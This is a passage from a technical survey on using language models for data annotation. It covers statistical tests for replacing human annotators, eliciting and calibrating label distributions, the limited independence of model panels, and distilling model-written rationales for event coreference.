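Average scores also hide large differences between texts. The winning model scored 60.1 on Old Church Slavonic and 85.4 on English fiction. Another trained model, only half a point behind it overall, dropped by about 15 points on the documents whose clusters spanned the most text, while the winner's score stayed about the same. A pilot on short extracts would miss a failure like that, so the pilot documents should be as long as those in the corpus.

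These scores measure how closely the programs' output matches reference clusters. To judge whether 74.32 is good enough to replace an annotator, a team would need to know how a second person scored on the same texts.

### Formal tests

With a small pilot, a model can match the human yardstick by luck. Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test, that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

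1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann. For each item, find the share of the other annotators whom the model matched and the share whom Ann matched.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Ann, and $\rho^h$, the share on which Ann did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that the model is cheaper, so a slightly worse model may still be acceptable.
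4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The statistic for step 3 is

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose that, on 100 items, the model does better than Ann on 12, Ann does better on 8, and they tie on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.92 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $t$ is about −3.1 and the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.001, so the model wins. With $\varepsilon = 0$, that probability is about 0.19 and the model doesn't win. The allowance can decide the outcome, so a team should fix it before seeing the results.

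Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. That is encouraging, but with up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may pass by luck. A team that chooses a combination this way should test it again on fresh items.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then recalculate it with the model in place of each person in turn. They repeat this on hundreds of random draws from the items (bootstrapping) to see how much alpha varies by chance. Their margin, the largest change that counts as negligible, is a fraction, chosen by the researcher, of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items. The model passes if separate tests show that it neither lowers nor raises alpha by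 more than the margin.

They applied the test to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on film ratings from MovieLens and on the truthfulness of politicians' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| | Film ratings | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
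| Margin (average and standard deviation) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for the model | Pass | Fail |

He and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to matters of taste than to fact-checking. On PolitiFact, the model avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle category. But the failure is hard to interpret. With 43 people in the group, including the model changed alpha by only 0.002, and even random labels lowered it by just 0.008. The margin also varied so much between runs that the test could hardly have given a clear answer.

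The pass on film ratings is also weak evidence, because the human annotators agreed only slightly with one another. The calculation also wrongly treats the bootstrap draws as independent observations, so a researcher can shrink the p-value by running more draws without collecting new labels.

Both tests need the same people to label all the items, or nearly all, which many projects can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, whose team includes all three of the researchers behind the alternative annotator test, remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw a few human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and compare agreement before and after. The model passes if the data show, with 95% confidence, that

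$$R_m + c(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

$R_h$ is agreement among people only, $R_m$ is agreement when the model is included, and $c$ is the largest proportional rise in disagreement the researcher will accept. The usual setting for $c$ is 0.1, with an adjustment for the number of labels drawn per item. If $R_h$ is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so $R_m$ has to stay above 0.56. Unlike the test by He and colleagues, this test doesn't fail a model for raising agreement.

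Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. The researchers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because the annotators then share too little common judgement for a model to preserve. Agreement is below that level in both of He and colleagues' datasets, so the test is not suitable for them.

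All three tests use a single answer per item from the model, so they don't measure whether its probabilities are good. A model that reliably gives the majority's answer can also pass, even if its answers never reflect a minority's reading.

Applying these tests to coreference takes more labour. In Hartmann's study, people needed one or two hours per 100 items, so three annotators could complete a pilot of that size in three to six hours of combined work. For coreference clusters, the natural item is a whole document, since the links within it depend on one another. The alternative annotator test accepts any measure of similarity, so a team could use B-cubed to compare the clusterings. If three people each annotated 50 articles of 1,000 tokens at 2,500 tokens an hour, the pilot would take 60 hours of combined work. A single annotator would need about 400 hours for one pass over a corpus of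 a million tokens, so the pilot could save time overall. For a corpus of 100,000 tokens, the pilot would take longer than annotating the whole corpus once by hand, which takes about 40 hours.

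## Getting label probabilities from a model

To supply soft labels, a model has to give a probability for every label the codebook allows. A project can read the probabilities the model computes for its next word, ask the model to state a distribution, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or poll several models.

### Two meanings of "80%"

The probability that a label is correct can differ widely from the share of annotators who would choose it. For example, the OntoNotes label for two generic uses of "cataract surgery" is almost certain, even if half of a group of hurried annotators would choose the other label. A team needs the probability of correctness to decide which labels an expert should recheck, and the annotator share to record human label variation.

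Suppose 100 people choose among three labels for an item and split 60/30/10. Model A gives the labels 95/4/1 and model B gives them 70/20/10. Both models put the same label first, so accuracy cannot tell them apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It is $-0.276 + 0.604 + 0.230$, or about 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), for model A and about 0.03 for model B. Most of A's divergence comes from the second label, which 30 people chose but to which the model gave very little probability.

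If A had given that label zero probability, the divergence would be infinite, which makes the measure awkward for hard labels. Many researchers therefore use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and averages the two results. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.14 for model A and 0.01 for model B.

Model A may still be the better guide to correctness. If the majority label is right on 95% of items like this one, 95% is the figure an expert needs when deciding what to recheck.

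*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses one score for predicting the majority label and two separate scores for predicting disagreement, partly because developers mostly optimise models to predict the majority label. The first disagreement score measures whether the model is less certain on items where people disagree more, and the second measures how far its probabilities are from the proportions of people's votes. A model whose uncertainty rises and falls with people's disagreement but is always too low does well on the first and badly on the second.

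### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated for correctness if about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. It is calibrated to people if, on average, 80% of annotators chose those labels. To check, a team sorts the labels into bins by probability, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of labels that are right or the average share of annotators who chose them. If a model gives 0.9 to 200 labels and 150 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that bin.

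Good calibration alone doesn't make label probabilities useful. About 5% of the topic-sorted pairs in ECB+ are true links, so a program that gave every pair a probability of 0.05 would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish true links from other pairs.

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's distributions by the same rule:

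$$q_k' = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. With $T = 2$, model A's 95/4/1 becomes 76/16/8, and its divergence from the human votes drops from 0.56 to 0.07. With $T = 3$, the distribution becomes 64/22/14 and the divergence drops to 0.02. The team picks the $T$ that best fits a sample with human labels, then applies it to the whole corpus.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so it can't correct a wrong top label. It also can't help much with a model that is biased towards one category, or with a model that is overconfident on some items and underconfident on others.

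### Reading token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a single letter, such as A for "same event", B for "different event" and C for "cannot decide", a team can read the probabilities of those three letters and rescale them to add up to 1. This is usually the cheapest method because it takes one very short call per item. It works only if the model's operator makes these probabilities available, and some commercial services don't.

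The most common problem is that the probabilities describe the next token rather than the label. Some of the probability may go to other ways of starting an answer, such as "Same" or "The". Reasoning models cause a worse problem. Before answering, such a model has usually written out reasoning that settles on one label, so the next token is close to certain. The team may see a probability of 0.99 on an item where a second run would have reached the opposite label.

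### Asking for a distribution

A team can also tell the model to write a probability for each label. This again takes one call, with a slightly longer answer, and works with any model.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each text with the coding instructions, and the models returned label probabilities without any explanation. On both datasets reported here, these probabilities were closer to the human votes than each model's top label alone. For 3,575 sentences, each labelled by five people as factual, opinion or mixed, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human votes was 0.13–0.16 with the probabilities and 0.26–0.30 with only the top label. The gain was smaller for 2,235 online comments labelled for hate speech, where the divergence was 0.18–0.28 with the probabilities and 0.23–0.33 with the top label.

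Beating a hard label is easy, because a hard label assigns zero probability to every minority view. Better evidence is that, among sentences a model called factual, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of annotators who agreed. The same held for opinion but not for "mixed", where knowing how people divide would be most useful. Wang and Li don't assume that the probabilities are calibrated. They are mainly interested in using them alongside a small set of human labels in regression, where the probabilities helped consistently.

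The prompt's wording matters because it determines what the model estimates. Wang and Li asked for category probabilities, which leaves open whether the model should report its own confidence or predict how annotators would vote. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, told Qwen3-32B that human annotators had rated the text and asked it to guess the distribution of their ratings. An instruction to consider the annotators' diverse perspectives brought a small but statistically significant improvement.

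A common fault of stated distributions is that the probabilities do not add up to 1. In Ruiz and colleagues' tests, 100% of answers were valid with two options, 99.3% on a six-point scale, and only 86.2% with eleven options, where the invalid answers often had this fault. Dividing each number by the total would repair many of them. The problem still matters for coreference, because a mention late in a passage can easily have more than ten candidates.

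### Averaging and choosing among answers

Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether extra computing improves stated distributions. They sampled ten distributions for each item, then either averaged them or selected one using best-of-N, a method that works well in mathematics. In best-of-N, a second model grades every step of the reasoning behind each answer, and the answer with the highest average grade is chosen.

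They measured success on rating scales with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. Moving every vote from 1 to 2 gives a distance of 1, and moving every vote from 1 to 6 gives a distance of 5. On sarcasm ratings, a single answer had an average distance of 1.00 from the human votes. Averaging ten answers reduced it to 0.91, while best-of-N left it at 1.01. On ratings of whether two questions mean the same thing, the distance was 1.96 for a single answer, 1.78 for averaging and 1.93 for best-of-N. Averaging helped on all four of their datasets, and best-of-N helped on hardly any.

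The failure was probably not a programming error, because the same code raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems. Ruiz and colleagues noticed that the model's reasoning about annotators was vaguer than its reasoning about mathematics, and much shorter than on the harder set of problems. They suspect the cause is that developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics, code and logic. Another possible reason for the failure is that the argument for a bad guess about a vote can read as well as the argument for a good one, so the grader has little basis for telling them apart.

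A perfect selector would have reduced the sarcasm distance to 0.51. This is a somewhat optimistic best case, because the researchers compared all ten answers with the human votes and kept the closest, even if it was close by luck.

### Predicting particular annotators

Ruiz and colleagues developed their system for LeWiDi 2025, a competition to predict how annotators' votes divide. Fifteen teams entered, and the averaging method came fifth. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions on the two datasets with rating scales using the Wasserstein distance. For the other two, they used versions of the Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the 60/30/10 example, that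 distance is 0.70 for model A and 0.20 for model B.

The three leading teams were Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter. Opt-ICL trained a language model on the competition data and included as many of one annotator's past labels in each prompt as would fit. DeMeVa showed a language model ten past labels from each annotator. Twinhter trained BERT, a much smaller model of an older type, on pairs of texts and annotators.

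| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| The same distribution for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random guesses | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

Lower scores are better, and scores can't be compared across columns. On irony, the best system did only modestly better than a baseline that gave every item the same distribution.

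All three leading teams predicted each annotator's label and then counted the predictions. This makes sense if much of the disagreement comes from stable habits. DeMeVa found, for example, that one of the four paraphrase annotators leaned towards positive ratings. Annotators' past labels helped Opt-ICL far more than their age, gender or other background, which made almost no difference.

The paraphrase and inference datasets suited this approach especially well because the same four people had labelled every item and written explanations that the systems could use. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new annotators. A project that copies the winners' method first has to collect a fair number of labels from the people whose labels it wants to predict. That might still save work if the same few annotators would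 otherwise label an entire corpus.

### Training a model to state distributions

With enough votes per item, a team can train the model to state better distributions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each item and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts with high rewards. The reward is

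$$r = \tilde{H}(p)\,\bigl[1 - D_{JS}(q, p)\bigr]$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, normally the square root of the divergence. $\tilde{H}(p)$ measures how evenly people divided, from 0 when they all agreed to 1 when they split equally among the labels. In the 60/30/10 example, $\tilde{H}(p)$ is 0.82, so model A's answer would score 0.51 and model B's 0.74.

The clearest results are for ChaosNLI, a collection of inference items with 100 human labels each.

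| Training | Distance from human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.603 |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 0.699 |
| Human distributions, all items weighted equally | 0.192 | 0.736 |
| Human distributions, with extra weight for divided items | 0.181 | 0.768 |

With base-2 logarithms, model A in the worked example is also 0.375 from the human votes, and model B is 0.10. Wu and colleagues' method therefore took the model from about as far off as A to somewhat worse than B. Training on majority labels raised accuracy but moved the model's distributions further from the human votes. Their headline reduction of 62.1% is relative to majority-label training, and the reduction relative to the untrained model is about 52%.

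The benefit of the extra weighting is doubtful. The training method Wu and colleagues describe divides each item's rewards by their spread across the attempts at that item. $\tilde{H}(p)$ is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out almost entirely. The exception is that items on which everyone agreed contribute nothing. The change from 0.192 to 0.181 may come from dropping those items or from chance. The much larger gain from training on distributions doesn't depend on the weighting.

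Gains were smaller for emotion labelling. On a speech dataset with 5 to 12 labels per clip, the distance was 0.640 without training, 0.580 with majority labels and 0.544 with the full method. Few projects collect the 100 votes per item that ChaosNLI has, so the ChaosNLI result is probably close to the best case.

### Counting repeated answers

If a team asks a model the same question 40 times and it answers "same event" 30 times, the estimated probability of that label is 0.75. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much the answers vary. It works on the same principle as temperature scaling but applies to each token as the model writes. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

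When a model answers in one token without reasoning, repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 only estimates the token probabilities, and it costs many times more than reading them directly. But sampling also works when those probabilities are hidden or the model reasons before answering. If a label's share of the answers is near 0.6, forty independent answers give a standard error of about 0.08. Ten answers give about 0.15, which is enough only for a rough idea.

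For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per text from each of four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B), ten at each of four temperatures. The 640,000 calls cost about $400, or about 2.5 cents for 40 answers about a short text. Half of the 4,000 texts were Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled using 28 categories, 27 emotions and "neutral".

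On the Reddit comments, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's was between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a small older model already trained on the same collection, did better, at 0.30, though its score may be too good if it had seen some of the test comments. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the correlation between the models' entropy and people's was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. That is too weak for a project to rely on the models' entropy to find the comments that people disagree about.

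These numbers make the models look worse than they are. With so few annotators, the human distribution is only a rough estimate. If six emotions were equally common reactions to a comment and three annotators each named a different one, a model that gave each emotion its true one-sixth share would still have a divergence of 0.31 from the annotators' labels. The sample also had four times the usual proportion of comments on which no two annotators shared a label. The four models were small or mid-sized and were given no examples.

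But small numbers of annotators can't explain all of the divergence. Even where all the annotators agreed, the models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Part of this may come from prompting the models to select every emotion that applied. On a comment where people agreed on one emotion, a model that names that emotion and one extra each time has a divergence of 0.31.

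The models did best where the wording reveals the emotion. GPT-5.4-mini's shares correlated with people's at 0.68 for gratitude, but at only 0.12 for realization, which a reader has to infer from context. Three of the models also chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points too often. Forty answers from a model with this bias mostly repeat it, which is the typical fault of this method.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence for every model, but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, from 0.547 to 0.454. Inoshita and colleagues warn that randomness in a model's output is not the same as differences between people.

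Recalibration helped somewhat. The researchers fitted each correction on 1,600 comments and tested it on the other 400, rotating until they had tested all 2,000. Temperature scaling lowered the divergence by 0.025 at most. Isotonic regression, which fits a separate rising curve for each emotion to map the model's share to people's share, lowered it by 12% to 14% for three models but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. Qwen3-8B had started with the best score, mainly because its predictions were cautious and often "neutral", which avoids large errors without tracking what people felt. No correction brought any model close to RoBERTa.

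In a related approach, the model first considers reasons for each label. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) and *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) derive label distributions from explanations in this way.

### Polling several models

If one model's labels keep showing the same tendencies, a team can use several models. Each model labels the item once, and the team counts how often each label appears. This requires one call per model, plus the extra work of running several systems.

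Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, treated each model answer as a participant's and gave the models the same instructions as the human annotators. They varied the answers by changing the generation settings, using models of different sizes from one family, or pooling unrelated models. Groups of models could produce distributions similar to people's on natural language inference, but the models also judged and disagreed in ways that people did not. Their explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. The researchers conclude that models should not simply replace human annotators where a project needs to represent the diversity of human judgement.

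Disagreement among models can still point to difficult items, as it did for Nakamura and colleagues, but a 9-to-4 split among their 13 models doesn't mean that about 69% of people would choose the majority label.

### Many models are not many opinions

Averaging helps when errors are independent, because one judge's mistake tends to cancel another's. Mistakes that judges share don't cancel. Let $r$ be the correlation between two judges' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the average of $n$ judges has a variance of $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. For independent judges it would be $1/n$. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

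$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the result is $32/16.5$, or about 1.9. Adding more judges hardly helps, since the value cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a correlation of about 0.5 between models' errors is realistic. They had 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, label 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI: MNLI and SNLI, which are inference tasks, and αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. On each task, the 32 models were equivalent to about two independent judges, measured by errors against the majority label. This implies an average correlation between 0.43 and 0.49.

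Those two judges are equal in quality to the models, not necessarily to people. To compare the panel with people, Li and colleagues measured the squared distance between the panel's vote shares and those of 100 annotators, then worked out how many randomly chosen annotators would come equally close. In the 60/30/10 example, one person's label has an expected squared distance of $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$, and the average of three people's labels has a third of that, 0.18. A panel with an error of 0.18 would therefore be as accurate as three people.

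| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, by errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human annotators, by distance from the vote shares | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human annotators, projected for unlimited similar models | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |

The 32 models reproduced the human vote shares about as well as two to four people would, and adding more models of the same kind would improve this almost not at all. On 1,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models did only as well as 1.5 people would. For a project that needs vote shares, a few more human votes per item could therefore help as much as a large panel of models. The result is less relevant to projects that need only the majority label, since one accurate model may get that right more often than a single annotator does.

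The models presumably share errors because they were trained on much the same text, though the study doesn't test this. Showing the answer options in a different order changed some of the labels, but the models still deviated from the human votes in more similar ways than they would have if the changes had been independent.

Choosing a panel's models carefully works better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. With the best replacements, the accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the panel's squared distance from people's vote shares fell by 10% to 25%. The most accurate models had been making many of the same mistakes. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so gains on new items are likely to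 be smaller.

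## Using the model's written reasons as labels

A probability of 0.8 for "same event" doesn't show which facts support the link. A written rationale can include them, which could help with pairs like two crime reports from Baltimore. In one, a 17-year-old "was shot and killed just after 10 p.m. Saturday". In the other, a 35-year-old "was shot and killed shortly before 10 p.m. Friday". The wording is almost the same, but the model can note in its rationale that the victims, nights and neighbourhoods differ.

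Nath and colleagues tested whether a small model can learn from such reasons. The teacher was LLaMA 2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The student was Longformer, a much smaller model that encodes text as numbers but doesn't generate it. The teacher generated about 138,700 rationales of roughly 300 tokens each for pairs of events from three collections: ECB+; the Gun Violence Corpus (GVC), whose reports closely resemble one another; and AIDA Phase 1, which covers the Russia-Ukraine conflict and includes conflicting accounts. Each prompt included the pair's two sentences and the human label, and asked for an "inner monologue" comparing the participants, actions, objects and locations.

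### How the student learns from a rationale

Training has two stages, each with a loss, a number that training tries to lower. In the clustering stage, the student encodes each pair of events as a list of numbers, $p$, and the rationale as another list, $r$. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} + \lambda\,\bigl[1 - \cos(p, r)\bigr]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$ is low when the student assigns the pair to the cluster that human annotators gave it. Pairs that don't corefer all go into one extra class. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student gives to the right class, so it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The other term pulls the encoding of a pair towards the encoding of its rationale, because the cosine is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction. The weight $\lambda$ sets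 the strength of this pull.

The distillation stage uses a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{pooled}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ compares the student's probability that two events corefer with the human label, again using the logarithm.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$ is the squared difference between the two models' attention values for the rationale. These values reflect how much each token draws on the others.
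- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pooled}}$ is the squared difference between the two models' overall encodings of the rationale. The teacher's has 4,096 numbers and the student's has 768, so the student also learns a conversion between them.

The best weights were 1 for $\lambda_1$ and 0.01 for $\lambda_2$. Nath and colleagues call the teacher's encodings in the last two parts "soft labels". Once trained, the student no longer needs rationales. It gives each new pair a probability, links pairs that score above 0.5, and puts connected mentions in the same cluster.

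### What the scores show

These are the B-cubed F1 scores on the test portions of the three collections:

| System | ECB+ | GVC | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 77.7 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 79.8 | 49.6 | 56.0 |
| Student with rationales simply paired with events | 81.8 | 75.3 | 58.1 |
| Student with distillation only | 84.4 | 82.5 | 61.5 |
| Student with clustering only | 85.9 | 80.6 | 61.2 |
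| Student with both | 86.8 | 84.3 | 64.5 |

The student did far better than its teacher, which had to answer in one word without seeing the human label. On GVC the teacher's recall was 89.5 but its precision was only 38.1, so it was merging many separate shootings. Adding distillation to clustering raised the student's score by 0.9 points on ECB+, 3.7 on GVC and 3.3 on AIDA. The gains were larger on GVC and AIDA, where different events are easier to confuse.

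None of the student rows shows performance without rationales, because the clustering stage uses them too. The nearest comparison is an earlier program by Ahmed, Nath and two co-authors, with the same kind of student and method of choosing pairs but no rationales. It scored 82.4 on ECB+ and 77.7 on GVC, which is 4.4 and 6.6 points below the full method. However, the full method's clustering stage also gave the new student extra training on human clusters. A version that kept $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$ but dropped the rationales would separate the two effects, but Nath and colleagues don't report one.

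Part of the gain may also come simply from the student learning the human label a second time. A rationale usually ends with a verdict, such as that two reports of a navy capturing pirates describe the same event, and the student learns to imitate the encoding of this text. Swapping each rationale for one written about a different pair with the same label would test this explanation.

The lead over earlier systems is small on ECB+. Nath and colleagues report a lead of 1.1 points over a 2021 system by Held, Iter and Jurafsky, but the 85.7 they compare against appears to be that system's average over three measures. Their detailed results list its B-cubed score as 86.6, which reduces the lead to 0.2. On GVC, the same correction increases the lead from 0.6 to 1.3. All the student scores come from single runs, so a difference of 0.2 is weak evidence of an improvement.

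How a student uses rationales matters, since just pairing them with events did no better than the earlier program without them. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found something similar on Chinese tasks such as topic classification and stance detection. Their smallest student averaged 73.4 after training on labels alone and 68.1 after training on labels followed by rationales. The usual loss averages over all tokens, so a one-token label gets about 0.3% of the weight when a 300-token rationale follows it. The average score rose to 77.0 when Shi and colleagues calculated separate losses for labels and rationales and added them. Nath and colleagues' loss also keeps the human label in a separate term, which may be one reason it worked.

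### Whether rationales replace human labels

Nath and colleagues' method uses human labels in the teacher's prompt, the cluster loss and the task loss. The experiment therefore suggests that rationales can add useful information to human labels, but it provides no evidence that rationales can replace any of those labels.

Nath and colleagues justify showing the label to the teacher with Bayes' rule. For a pair of events $x$, its human label $g$ and the text of a rationale $t$,

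$$P(t \mid x, g) \propto P(t \mid x)\; P(g \mid x, t)$$

They then drop the term $P(g \mid x, t)$, reasoning that the human label is the truth. But that is valid only if every rationale the teacher might write supports the human label equally well, in which case showing the label would not change what the teacher wrote. The teacher's own answers on GVC suggest that, without the label, it would often have written rationales for linking two separate shootings, so the label probably had a large effect on its rationales.

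A test of replacement would need at least four students, trained on the same articles and scored against human labels on new ones:

- Student A gets human labels for every pair and no rationales.
- Student B gets human labels for a tenth of the pairs and nothing else.
- Student C gets the same tenth, plus the teacher's own labels for the other pairs.
- Student D gets everything that C gets, plus rationales that the teacher wrote before choosing its labels.

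If D performed nearly as well as A and clearly better than B, the model would have replaced most of the human labelling. If D also beat C, the rationales would account for some of the improvement. The researchers would have to repeat each run several times and count the hours people spent on the codebook, the pilot and any checking.

Rationales written with the label in view could still reduce the number of human labels a project needs. If a student trained on half of the human labels with rationales matched one trained on all of them without rationales, the project could stop labelling halfway. Nath and colleagues always used the full training sets, so they didn't test this either.

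### Checking the rationales

Nath and colleagues asked members of their lab to rate 12 rationales, six from ECB+ and six from GVC. Four people rated each set on seven questions. They gave high scores for factual accuracy and plausibility, and said the reasoning overlapped substantially with how they would have thought about the pair. They also judged that the rationales contained little new information. For annotation this is mostly a good sign, because evidence for a link should come from the documents, though the researchers see room for improvement.

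This evidence is weak, partly because the teacher had generated about 121,000 rationales for those two collections. The raters also saw the human label beside each rationale they judged, which makes it easier to accept an argument for that label. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was about 0.22 for ECB+ and 0.06 for GVC, close to chance. Alpha can be this low even when raters rarely disagree, because when almost all ratings are high, the expected disagreement $D_e$ is small and a few stray ratings can push alpha towards 0. But with alpha this low, the average scores are a poor guide to the quality of any particular rationale.

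Nath and colleagues found an error in the model's rationale for a pair of GVC articles. One article reports that a three-year-old was killed in a car in Stockton, California. The other names the girl and adds that she was pronounced dead at a hospital. In its rationale, the model wrote that both articles mentioned the hospital, but only one did. Annotators use shared details to link reports, so falsely claiming that a detail is shared is a serious error. It is also hard to spot, because the detail is true and appears in one of the articles. Nath and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

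### Reasons written to fit an answer

Showing a model the answer and asking it to explain is still a common way to produce training data. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects written reasoning, gave GPT-5 mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a short summary of the steps leading to that answer.

Shi and colleagues had two people rate 100 rationales generated under different prompts. Including the correct label in the prompt improved the ratings considerably, because the model only had to explain the label instead of solving the task as well. When the label was wrong, the rationales became repetitive and incoherent.

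The drawback is that the explanation may have nothing to do with how anyone would reach the answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) calls an explanation a "spurious post-hoc rationale" if it is constructed afterwards to fit a known output and doesn't reflect what actually produced that output. Its central point is that nobody can distinguish such a rationale from a genuine one by looking only at the input, the explanation and the answer.

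Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that training a model on solutions written with the answer in view lowered its score in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer and an instruction to reach it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which was about the same as the original model. The other copy scored 78.9%.

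The solutions written towards a known answer tended to give it early and then justify it. In one test, Lee and colleagues took the solutions that stated the answer in their first fifth and deleted only the line where it first appeared, about 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. The instruction mattered more than seeing the answer. Telling the model to derive the result before stating the answer reduced the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3.

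It is unclear how far this applies to coreference. Nath and colleagues' student never writes reasons, so it can't learn to state an answer first and then justify it. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on multiple-choice tests, which are closer to choosing a label from a codebook. However, those students had trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show that rationales written to justify a multiple-choice label are harmless. A team can easily avoid most of the risk by having the model reason before it receives any label, or at least by telling it to examine the evidence first.

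### From explanations to label distributions

Explanations can also help a model estimate how people's votes divide. *Seeing the Big through the Small* tested this on 341 natural language inference items, each with four expert explanations and 100 crowd votes from ChaosNLI for comparison. The researchers put the explanations into the prompt as comments, asked the model to choose one of three labels, and turned its scores for the three answer letters into a distribution. They averaged over different orders of the options because models often favour whichever comes first.

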